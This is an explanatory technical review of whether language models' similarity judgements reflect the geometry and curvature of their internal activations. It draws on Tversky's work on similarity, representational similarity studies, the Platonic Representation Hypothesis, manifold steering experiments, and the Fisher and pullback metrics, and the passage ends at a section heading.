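All these methods treat dissimilarity as a distance. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that human judgements break the rules for a metric. In some recognition experiments, people identified an item as a different one more often than as itself, although a metric puts every item at distance zero from itself. Judgements can also be asymmetric. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. The triangle inequality looks doubtful too, since Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia seem very different.

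Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead. If A and B are the features of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

The three terms cover the features the items share, those only a has, and those only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. For example, North Korea and China might share features worth 3, while North Korea has others worth 1 and China has others worth 5. With θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 5 − 0.5 = −2.5.

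Asymmetry doesn't rule out an underlying symmetric space. If an item's prominence is the sum of its features' prominence, the difference between the two orders of comparison in Tversky's formula is (α − β)(f(B) − f(A)), which depends only on how prominent each item is by itself. A model could therefore combine a symmetric distance with a separate prominence score for each item. Averaging the two orders, as Marjieh and colleagues did, removes this difference but also hides any asymmetry that might show the distance model to be wrong.

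Language models may have less of this asymmetry than people. Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, tested eight models on the 21 pairs of countries from a study by Tversky and Gati, using three wordings and four levels of randomness, for a total of 96 settings. To count as human-like, a setting had to give significantly higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, but no significant difference when both orders appeared in one prompt. The paper reports nine such settings but lists only eight. With a 5% significance threshold, about five of 96 tests would show a significant order effect by chance, so this is weak evidence for the human pattern. The models were also much older than current ones.

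The triangle inequality is harder to test. Tversky concedes that ratings cannot easily refute it, because adding a constant to every dissimilarity can remove a violation without changing their order. For example, dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. However, if any constant can be added, the ratings no longer support a conclusion about curvature. In the colour example, adding 4.24 to the distances of 3 and 6 turns points on the equator of a sphere into the corners of a flat square.

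It also doesn't answer Tversky's deeper point, that people select different features for different comparisons. If people compare one pair of countries in a triangle by geography and another by politics, the three judgements don't belong to a single space. Simple items that vary along a few continuous dimensions, such as colours, are therefore better than countries for testing curvature. Tversky also noted that many researchers considered spatial models suitable for colours and tones.

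### Has anyone given a model a midpoint test?

No published study appears to have used matching or midpoint tasks to test whether a model's judgements have constant curvature, though some experiments resemble parts of such a test.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) adapted tasks from human psychophysics for language models, which estimate a length, location, distance or duration. The tasks transferred well, but each concerns a single quantity, so they cannot test for intrinsic curvature.

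Completing a word analogy is similar to completing an equal interval. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 846 problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" In a flat space, the predicted answer D is at B − A + C, which completes a parallelogram. The researchers used GloVe's word embeddings to rank about 2.2 million words by their closeness to this point. The top 0.1% contained 86% of the models' answers and 78% of people's. But the top 0.1% is about 2,200 words, and it contained slightly more of the models' answers (89%) when words were ranked only by their similarity to C. GloVe's space is also flat, so the results cannot show whether a curved space would fit the models' answers better.

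A direct test could use colour patches of equal brightness and a vision-language model. Rather than ask for ratings, the experimenter would show two pairs of patches, ask which pair differs more, and adjust one patch until the model chose each pair equally often. Such matches don't depend on a rating scale, so the conversions that gave the four colours different geometries would no longer matter. The test would have four steps:

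1. Choose patches A and B, then adjust C until it differs from each of them as much as they differ from each other. The three patches form an equilateral triangle, whose side we can call 1.
2. Find the midpoint M of B and C, the patch that is equally different from both and as similar as possible to both.
3. Bisect the side from A to B repeatedly to obtain patches at known fractions of its length, such as ¾, 13/16 and ⅞. Compare each one's difference from A with the difference between A and M.
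4. Repeat the process in other parts of the colour space, in other orientations and with larger and smaller triangles.

The third step measures the triangle's median, which is 0.866 in flat space. If the median fell between 13/16 (0.8125) and 7/8 (0.875), the curvature would lie between about −1.8 and 0.24. Further bisection would narrow this range, but each added midpoint would add error. To compare curvatures in different regions, the experimenter would need a common unit of length, and could get one by adjusting a pair of patches in the new region until they differed as much as A and B. The experimenter would reject constant curvature if estimates from different regions differed by more than estimates from repeated settings of the same triangle.

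A model might also favour one answer or one side of the image. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable precaution used in an image-comparison experiment. The researchers varied which letter stood for which side, so that a preference for a letter could not be mistaken for a perceptual preference. For colour patches, the experimenter should also check whether the model's midpoints are just averages of the pixel values, since such averaging would make its colour space appear flat. Finally, running the same procedure on simulated observers, with known curvature and as much noise as the model's answers, would show the smallest change in curvature the test could detect.

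## How well do a model's judgements agree with its own internal distances?

With an open language model, researchers can record both the answers and the activations and check how closely they match. Psychologists who infer a perceptual space from people's answers have no separate measurement of that space to compare them with. In language models, the match depends heavily on how researchers question the model and which part of the network they measure.

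### Comparing two tables of similarities

Activations have coordinates and answers don't, but representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs only a table of similarities for each. Suppose the items are "dog", "cat" and "car", with these values:

| Pair | Similarity of activations | Similarity from answers |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| dog–car | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| cat–car | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns, which is 0.89 here. Some researchers correlate the ranks instead, which gives 0.5 because the columns put the two less similar pairs in opposite orders. Adding a constant to a column, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes neither score. Three pairs are far too few for a conclusion, but 5,000 words make about 12.5 million pairs.

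### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, made this comparison for eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 common English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million trials from two tasks.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue noun and 16 candidate nouns, and picked the two candidates most similar or closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, enough for every other noun to appear as a candidate exactly once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and produced five associated words. It did this 126 times per cue, so both tasks gave a little over 600 responses for each cue.

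They then counted the responses to each cue, giving more weight to words that were unusually common for that cue. Two cues counted as similar if the model tended to pick the same words for both, so "dog" and "cat" could be similar even if the model never picked "cat" for "dog".

For the internal similarities, the researchers recorded each noun's activation at every layer in four ways:

- averaged over 50 sentences from the web
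- in a question asking what the word means
- in the instructions for the forced-choice task, without the candidates
- in the instructions for the free-association task

They subtracted the average activation from each vector and computed the cosine similarities between vectors. The table shows how well these similarities matched the two sets of answers and three other sources. FastText is a set of static word embeddings, and the consensus is the average similarity across all layers of the other seven models. Neighbour overlap is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that two similarity tables have in common.

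| Compared with the model's activations | Mean correlation | Overlap of 5 nearest | Overlap of 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | lower than for 5 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Forced choice clearly recovers some of the structure in the activations, since two unrelated tables would share only about 0.1% of their five nearest neighbours and 4% of their 200 nearest. But typically only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in the activations is also among the five nearest in the answers, and a correlation of 0.43 explains only about 18% of the variation. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that forced choice achieves 58% of the consensus's correlation without access to activations, but it explains only about a third as much of the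 variation.

### Why forced choice does better

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how much responses overlap. A candidate appears only once per cue, so the 610 or so usable choices for a cue are all different words. Even if the model chose at random, two cues would share about 74 of them, and related cues can share many more. In free association, the model repeated itself often and gave only about 22 different words per cue, from an open vocabulary of many thousands. Two cues will often have no responses in common, and their similarity is then zero whether they are loosely related or unrelated.

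The neighbour overlaps fit the sparse-data explanation. Free association was almost as good as forced choice at finding a word's five nearest neighbours, but fell behind for larger neighbourhoods. Compressing the free-association table into fewer dimensions, which fills in some of the missing overlap, also improved its match with the activations, but the same compression made little difference to forced choice. Sparse data may not be the whole explanation, though, because the tasks also differ, and the first word that comes to mind in free association need not be a similar one.

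Free association gives almost no information about long distances. This is a drawback for studying curvature, because short distances provide little information about it.

Forced choice did better in 20 of 21 noun categories and tied in the other. Its lead was largest for abstract words, such as those for thoughts and feelings, and smaller for plants, animals and food.

### Which internal distances?

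A model's internal distances differ by layer and by prompt. Forced-choice judgements had a mean correlation of 0.46 with distances between activations from either set of task instructions, 0.43 with those from the question about meaning, and 0.35 with those from activations averaged over web sentences. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network for the three fixed prompts and about 72% of the way through for the web sentences. The highest average correlation for any model and prompt was 0.55, for Gemma 2 9B, and the lowest was 0.08, for Qwen2.5 7B.

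This is probably because a noun's activation in an ordinary sentence also reflects the sentence's topic and the sense in which the noun is used. Averaging over 50 sentences mixes these topics and senses together, whereas a fixed prompt changes only the noun.

The free-association instructions worked as well as the forced-choice instructions at bringing out the geometry that the model uses for forced choice. Fixed prompts also improved the match with FastText, from 0.15 to 0.21, and with the other models, from 0.57 to about 0.8. These prompts seem to measure word meaning more cleanly in general, rather than in a way suited to one task.

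### How much is common to all models?

The consensus predicts a model's internal similarities much better than the model's own answers do. Averaging the activations of several open models might therefore give a better estimate of the word similarities inside a closed model than questioning the closed model would. This assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones, which were all of similar size.

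To find out what the answers add, Schiekiera and colleagues trained a regression on 80% of the words and used it to predict similarities between the rest. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, it explained 56.9% of the variation on average. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association instead raised it by 0.2. The gain from forced choice reached as high as 15.9 points, for Gemma 2 9B with web sentences. The average gain from forced choice fell to 0.4 points when the researchers did not subtract the average activation first.

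Forced choice by itself accounts for roughly 18% of the variation, so other models or ordinary word embeddings also provide most of what it recovers. This shared part is real information about the model, but it means that a good match between answers and activations is weak evidence that the answers reveal anything specific to that model.

The answers differ between models. A classifier given a cue's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time. With free association it was correct 58.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But a model can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to its internal geometry. For example, if one model's choices were more erratic, its similarities would all be lower, which could be enough to identify it. A more direct test would check whether each model's answers match its own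 activations better than those of the other seven models.

### When answers and activations differ

Linhardt and colleagues also looked at both answers and activations, but compared each with human judgements. They used 2,539 triplets of words for which at least 17 people had said which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. They asked the model the same question in words to get its answers, and counted the word with the higher cosine similarity to the third as the choice made by its activations. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the human majority for some of the models trained to follow instructions, using the best layer for each.

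| Model | Activations | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On average, a person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Even the smallest models' activations agreed with the majority nearly as often, but the models' answers were no better than guessing. Only 4% of the smallest Qwen model's answers were in the wrong format, so formatting explains little of the gap. A map built from this model's answers would badly misrepresent its activations.

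Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the activations may roughly limit how human-like the answers can be. Two models that reason at length before answering are an exception. Their activations scored only 0.64 and 0.71, but the larger model's answers scored 0.80. Linhardt and colleagues speculate that such models can work out the comparison in text, so they depend less on activations that already place similar words close together. If so, even an accurate map of the answers could describe distances that no single layer contains.

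The study compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers and activations with people's choices, and both scored 0.82. These equal scores don't show how well the answers and activations agree with each other. They would agree on every triplet if they made the same mistakes, but on only 64% if their mistakes were all on different triplets.

This helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree about models of 7 billion parameters or more. Linhardt's team found that answers and activations did equally well, while Schiekiera's found only a moderate correlation between them. Many of the triplets are also easy, such as whether "watermill" or "fingerlike" is closer to "waterwheel", and the correct choice depends only on which of two distances is smaller. Schiekiera's correlation depends on the sizes of similarities across a whole vocabulary, and the reported figure is an average over all layers rather than the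 result for the best layer.

The sizes of the distances also fit human judgements less well than their order does. Linhardt and colleagues tested whether people agreed more often when one word was much closer than the other in the activations, and the correlation was below 0.4 for every model. In some triplets, the activations reflected a different kind of similarity. Most people said "meow" was closer to "cat" than "rat" was, but the activations of every model without instruction training put "rat" closer.

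### How similarity scores can mislead

The strong consensus among Schiekiera's models is relevant to a wider dispute over whether different models' representations converge. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared picture of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. Much of the evidence was that similarity scores between language and vision models rise as the models become more capable.

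*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of these scores also rise when models merely become larger. One popular score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of inner products, including each item's inner product with itself. When vectors have many more dimensions than there are items, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so every such table has large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, and any two of them look alike. For 1,024 items and two unrelated sets of random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, linear CKA is about 0.8. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), published by the researchers' university, EPFL, Brbić explains that their starting point was that two untrained, independent models should not appear similar.

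Deeper models also tend to get higher reported scores by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, and deeper models allow more comparisons.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which item in one model corresponds to which item in the other, recalculate the score, and repeat this hundreds of times. If τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, an observed score s becomes

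(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. With τ = 0.8, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. When the reported score is the highest over all layers, they also take the highest over all layers for each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the best rotation of one model's points onto the other's, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance. The researchers conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, even at short range.

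The correction probably makes little difference to Schiekiera's results. RSA leaves out the diagonal of the table, and Gröger and colleagues found that its score for unrelated random vectors stays near zero however many dimensions the vectors have. Schiekiera's team also averaged over layers rather than choosing the best one. A weak trend between language and vision models also doesn't rule out close agreement among language models trained on similar text.

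Even the agreement about neighbours may be limited. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models share fewer nearest neighbours as the number of items grows. The test becomes stricter because a dog's nearest neighbours may be any other dogs in a small collection, but are the most similar dogs in a large one. The models agreed well on broad classes but less well on the order of items within a class. Among recent models, those with better language ability no longer agreed more closely with vision models.

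### Swapping activations between models

Other evidence suggests that language models' representations share more than the same neighbours. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can use another's activations. They gave a model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with another model's activation at "France". If the replacement works, the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris".

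Before the swap, they converted the donor's activation z into the recipient's space with the formula

μ_B + sR(z − μ_A),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations in the donor and recipient, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and s is a single scale factor. They fitted R and s on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew, then tested them on facts about other subjects.

Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the median success rate was 41%. Using the recipient's own activation for "France" worked 55% of the time, so some of the loss comes from the swap itself. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. More flexible mappings, which can stretch some directions more than others, rarely did better. Ordinary ridge regression, for example, was significantly better for one pair and worse for eleven. Going from one model to another through a third preserved 99% of the direct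 rotation's success.

These results are compatible with Gröger's because Cheng and colleagues studied only language models and asked whether a mapping works, while Gröger's team asked whether similarity between language and vision models grows with ability. The earlier *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* also transferred features between language models, but it used mappings that can stretch space, so their success is weaker evidence of matching distances than success with a rotation.

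Rotations also have theoretical support. LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proves that joint-embedding predictive architectures trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to one rotation. The result requires the models to learn from pairs of observations of the same scene. Next-word prediction instead pairs parts of a single document. In that case the theorem only limits how far the representations can differ, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary language models match in this way.

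Trask (2026) goes much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, arguing that AI companies are spending billions of dollars to create copies of nearly the same AI. A 41% success rate at recalling simple facts, in models of at most 27 billion parameters, doesn't support such a broad conclusion.

None of these studies measured curvature. Schiekiera's correlations can be high even when curvature isn't preserved, and Linhardt's choices depend only on the order of distances. Cheng's result comes closest, because if two models' activations were related by an exact rotation with one scale factor, all distances would change by the same factor, and a surface of constant curvature in one model would correspond to a surface of constant curvature in the other. But a swap can succeed even if the mapping preserves only enough to distinguish France from other countries. A rotation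 that kept only 256 directions per model still had about three-quarters of the full rotation's success, so the test does not rule out large differences in the remaining directions.

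## Does behaviour follow the internal geometry when activations are changed?

A model's answers and activations could have similar geometries without one causing the other, because both depend on the training text, where "Monday" occurs more often with "Tuesday" than with "Thursday". To find out whether the arrangement of activations affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. Wurgaft and colleagues did this in May 2026, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B.

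### One curve for activations and one for outputs

They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At the end of each prompt, they recorded the activation at layer 28 of 32 and the probabilities for the next token. They reduced these to eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for all other tokens. They then averaged the activations and probabilities over all questions with the same answer, which gave one average activation and one average output for each day.

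The researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average activations, using 64 principal components. They fitted another curve through the seven average outputs, which also formed a loop in calendar order. The model gave most of the probability to one day and spread much of the rest over neighbouring days. Other researchers had already found the loop in the activations, but not the one in the outputs.

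Wurgaft and colleagues compared outputs using the Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of two lists of probabilities, divided by √2. It is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no possible answers in common. They measured lengths along each curve by adding up many short steps.

They repeated the experiment for months, which also form a loop, and for letters and ages, which form open curves. The table gives the main results, including those from two steering experiments described below.

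| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distances along the output curve: | | | | |
| distances along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| straight lines between activations | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Output energy when steering: | | | | |
| along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
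| Match with the activation curve (R²): | | | | |
| path optimised for behaviour | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately a scaled isometry, meaning that lengths along one are roughly proportional to lengths along the other. The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The researchers supplied the order of the letters and ages, and distances along an open curve add up, so the distances along two curves can be highly correlated even when the individual gaps are not proportional. For example, if the gaps between four letters are 1, 1 and 1 along one curve and 1, 2 and 1 along the other, the six distances between pairs of letters still have a correlation of 0.94.

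For weekdays and months, the order came from the activations. But the weekday comparison also used four interpolated points for each pair of days, so 84 of its 91 points were taken from the fitted curves rather than averaged from real activations or outputs.

### Steering along the curve

In the first steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's, such as from Tuesday's to Friday's, in 50 steps. At each step, they replaced the activation at the end of a prompt and let the remaining layers run as usual. They averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

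Steering along the curve moved the probability smoothly from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, while steering along a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the halfway point of some straight-line runs, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single answer. Sarfati and colleagues had found a similar advantage for curved paths when steering a model's estimate of a mean.

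The output energy in the table measures how far the steered outputs depart from natural ones. For each step it takes

−log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ),

where p is the steered output and q is the nearest point on the output curve, and adds up the results. Straight lines had 2.8 times as much energy on average. For ages, the energies correspond to a typical overlap Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ) of about 0.90 along the curve and 0.76 along the straight line. For weekdays the figures are 0.993 and 0.982, so most steps on the straight line also gave nearly natural outputs. This is what one would expect if the jumps between days take up only a few of the 50 steps.

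The two kinds of steering also changed different amounts of the activation. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. Steering along the straight line replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages, which removed everything specific to the prompt. This difference, rather than the path, could account for some of the extra energy.

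### From outputs back to activations

The second experiment started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search began with a straight line between two averages and adjusted it until the steered outputs matched the chosen path as closely as possible. In all four tasks, the paths it found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, even though the search did not use that curve. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI company behind the work, points out that the two geometries "need not align at all".

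The match is only partial, particularly for ages, and two choices made it more likely. The search could use only the 32 directions in which the activations varied most, which excluded most of the space. The researchers also compared the paths only in the directions along which the activation curve extends, so differences in other directions didn't lower the score. For months, letters and ages, they added a penalty because the search could otherwise find shortcuts through unusually long activation vectors, which shows that unnatural activations can still produce natural outputs.

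In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead found paths for the same four tasks by training a network to place activations so that straight-line distances matched the Hellinger distances between outputs. They didn't give the network the averages or their order. Steering with this network reached the intended answer in every task. Its output energy was 12 times lower than the baselines' for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months, but higher than theirs for letters and ages. A path based on outputs can therefore produce more natural behaviour than the fitted activation curve, but it doesn't always.

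### Does the layer matter?

At layer 28, only a few layers remain before the output, so the activations may resemble the outputs because the model has nearly finished computing them. Gupta and colleagues steered the same model around a weekday loop at layer 2, using ordinary sentences instead of questions. Equal steps around the loop no longer had equal effects, as the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, in seven jumps. At layer 28, the change was smoother.

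The contrast between days and gaps increased from layer to layer, so it did not arise only in the final conversion to probabilities. It also appeared with the prompts that Wurgaft's team used, although its size varied. Distance along the loop at layer 2 is therefore not proportional to change in behaviour. Inferring the early loop from the outputs would produce seven separate clusters rather than an evenly spaced circle.

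Gupta and colleagues also used prompts that ended just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" along the loop towards Tuesday or Thursday had almost no effect on the predicted hour. An equally large change in a direction outside the loop, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours, so the activation does affect the predicted time.

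The importance of curved structure may also differ between models. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) projected activations onto their local tangent directions, the straight directions that best approximate a curved structure near a point. This made OLMo and LLaMA worse at arithmetic problems known to involve curved representations, but improved Qwen's results on every test. The worse results suggest that OLMo and LLaMA use information outside the tangent directions, but given Qwen's improvement, we cannot assume that every language model does.

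### A model that predicts video

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The network receives a video frame and an action and predicts the next frame. When they steered its activations along a curve fitted to the car's positions, the predicted car moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line instead, the predicted car became blurred or ambiguous in the middle and then jumped to its destination.

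Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.996 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances between activations. But the network doesn't output probabilities for positions. The researchers calculated them from the distances between an activation and points on the activation curve, so the two curves were bound to have related geometries. The predicted frames are better evidence that the path matters.

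### The pullback metric

These experiments suggest measuring distances between activations by their effects on the output. The pullback metric does this for small changes. If an activation h changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how quickly each output coordinate changes with each activation coordinate. Given a metric g for outputs, the pullback metric is

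G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h),

and the squared length of δ is δᵀGδ.

Suppose a model has two possible next tokens and two activation coordinates. The first token has probability p and log-odds 2h₁, and h₂ has no effect. The Fisher information metric g measures how easily two distributions can be distinguished from samples. Under this metric, a small step dh₁ has squared length 4p(1 − p)dh₁². A step of 0.1 along h₁ has length 0.1 when the tokens are equally likely, but only about 0.02 when p is 0.99. A step along h₂ has length zero, so h₂ is a blind direction.

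For this choice of g, half the squared length of a small step approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared this prediction with the actual KL divergence in 99 measurements on 11 models. The ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

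Blind directions are very common. The weekday outputs are eight numbers that add up to 1, so they can vary in at most seven independent ways. This means that at least 4,089 of Llama's 4,096 directions are blind at any activation. When the outputs cover the full vocabulary, more directions have some effect, but few have a large one. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculated the metric's effective rank, a count of directions that gives less weight to those with little effect. In GPT-2 Small, it was 2–17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2%, or about eight directions, although this estimate included only the 50 strongest.

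A direction that doesn't affect the output at one activation can affect it at another. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Prompt Geometry* about the pullback metric on prompts, where distances are between token embeddings. They changed one token at a time in 200 messages to an imaginary bank and tried to predict how much each edit would change a model's next-token probabilities. For Qwen3-0.6B, the rank correlation was 0.21 with straight-line distance and 0.84 with pullback length along the line between the two prompts. Pullback distance is defined by changes in output, so it should predict them. This result therefore doesn't show that the model's internal points have the same geometry when measured independently.

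Blind directions allow two different activations to be at distance zero, so the pullback metric is not strictly a metric. Wurgaft's definition adds a small multiple of ordinary distance, εI, to G. Oozeer and colleagues consider this term essential to the metric, and note that Wurgaft's team defined G but did not calculate the Jacobian. With this term, lengths in blind directions depend entirely on ε, so a curvature calculated from the whole metric could depend on it too.

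Certainty causes a related problem, because lengths in the two-token example shrink towards zero as p approaches 1. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* that the Fisher version is troublesome for classifiers because of neural collapse, in which representations of the same class contract towards a single point.

### Why every output lies on a sphere

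The Hellinger distance uses the square roots of the probabilities, which places every possible output on a sphere of radius 1, in the part where no coordinate is negative. The vector (√p₁, …, √pₙ) has length 1 because its squared entries are the probabilities, which add up to 1. With three outcomes, this part of the sphere is a triangle with three right angles, and its corners are the three completely certain predictions.

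*On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) uses 2√pᵢ instead, which gives a sphere of radius 2. Lengths along this sphere agree with the Fisher information metric, and the distance between two outputs is

2 arccos Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ).

The curvature is 1/2², or ¼, as *The analytic dually flat space of the mixture family* (2021) notes, and it is the same everywhere and in every direction. The outputs of an untrained network lie on the same sphere, so this curvature is not evidence of what a model has learned.

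Chentsov's theorem, which Picozzi cites, gives a good reason to choose this metric. According to the theorem, it is the only metric, apart from scale, that stays the same under transformations that preserve statistical information. The changes of hidden coordinates that Cain described don't affect it either. *A Generalized Parallelogram Rule for Proportional Analogies on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) also considers an alternative, the Aitchison metric, which compares the logarithms of probability ratios and makes the same space flat.

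Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from the KL divergence, which leads to two kinds of straight line. One averages the probabilities and the other averages their logarithms. Neither is a shortest path under the Fisher metric. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.59, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.40, and another prompt swaps the two cities. The output halfway between them depends on the geometry:

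| Halfway point | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Midpoint on the sphere | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Average of the logarithms | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The last row is also the midpoint under the Aitchison metric. Whether a midpoint test on output probabilities indicates a sphere or a flat space would therefore depend on which distance the experimenter used to define the midpoint.

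The sphere also affects the pullback metric. Suppose a model's activations could produce every possible set of weekday probabilities. If we treat activations with the same output as one point and leave out the εI term, the pullback geometry is part of a seven-dimensional sphere, so its curvature is constant however the activations are arranged. An informative test therefore has to examine the smaller surface formed by the outputs the model actually produces.

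Such a surface can have a different curvature from the sphere that contains it. Suppose a model predicts a row and a column of a grid independently, and each prediction varies along a single curve. The squared Fisher length of a small change is then the sum of the squared lengths for the row and the column, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the surface is intrinsically flat.

### Grids and cylinders

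The weekday, month, letter and age structures are curves, so they have no intrinsic curvature. Wurgaft and colleagues also studied two surfaces, which could have intrinsic curvature. For the first, they assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk between neighbouring points. For the second, they arranged 81 nouns in a nine-by-nine cylinder. Llama had to learn each arrangement from the prompt, and with the cylinder it gave more than 80% of the probability to valid next words.

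The researchers fitted one smooth surface to the average activations and another to the average outputs. Distances along the two surfaces correlated at 0.99 for both the grid and the cylinder, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 when they measured the activation distances in straight lines. Steering along the activation surface could change the row while leaving the column nearly the same, or the reverse. Straight-line steering again caused jumps. Since the arrangements were arbitrary, the match can't come from how often these nouns occur together in the training text.

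An exact scaled isometry would preserve constant curvature, but a high correlation between distances doesn't guarantee this. For example, a square whose corners are each at distance 1 from its centre has sides of 1.41 in the plane, 1.27 on a sphere of radius 1 and 1.51 in the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, while its diagonals are 2 in all three. The ten distances between the corners and centre have a correlation of 0.98 between the plane and the sphere, and 0.95 even between the sphere and the hyperbolic plane.

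The distances are also unsuitable for a curvature test. Wurgaft and colleagues call them geodesic distances, but they measured each one along the path that is straight in the coordinates of the original grid or cylinder, without searching for the shortest path across the surface. On a globe of radius 1, two points at 60 degrees north and a quarter-turn apart in longitude are 0.785 apart along their line of latitude, but only 0.723 apart along the great circle. Treating the longer distance as the shortest would give the wrong curvature.

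In plots, the activation surface for the grid looks like part of a sphere. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to the random walk, which visits inner points more often than outer ones. The surface could have positive intrinsic curvature, but a plot of a few principal components doesn't establish this. Because the fitted surface is a smooth function of the grid coordinates, one could calculate its curvature at every point, and likewise for the output surface. With only 25 averages to fit, the result would depend partly on how the method interpolates between them.

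## When is behaviour evidence about internal curvature?

To infer the internal geometry of a closed model from its answers, a researcher has to reason roughly like this:

1. The model's similarity judgements fit a space of constant curvature K.
2. The judgements depend on distances between the model's activations.
3. Therefore, the activations lie on a surface of curvature K.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The model may convert internal distances into answers by an unknown rule, and a different rule would imply a different curvature. The fit may also be too coarse to distinguish one curvature from another. Even if the fit is perfect, quite different activations can produce the same answers.

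### From distances to answers

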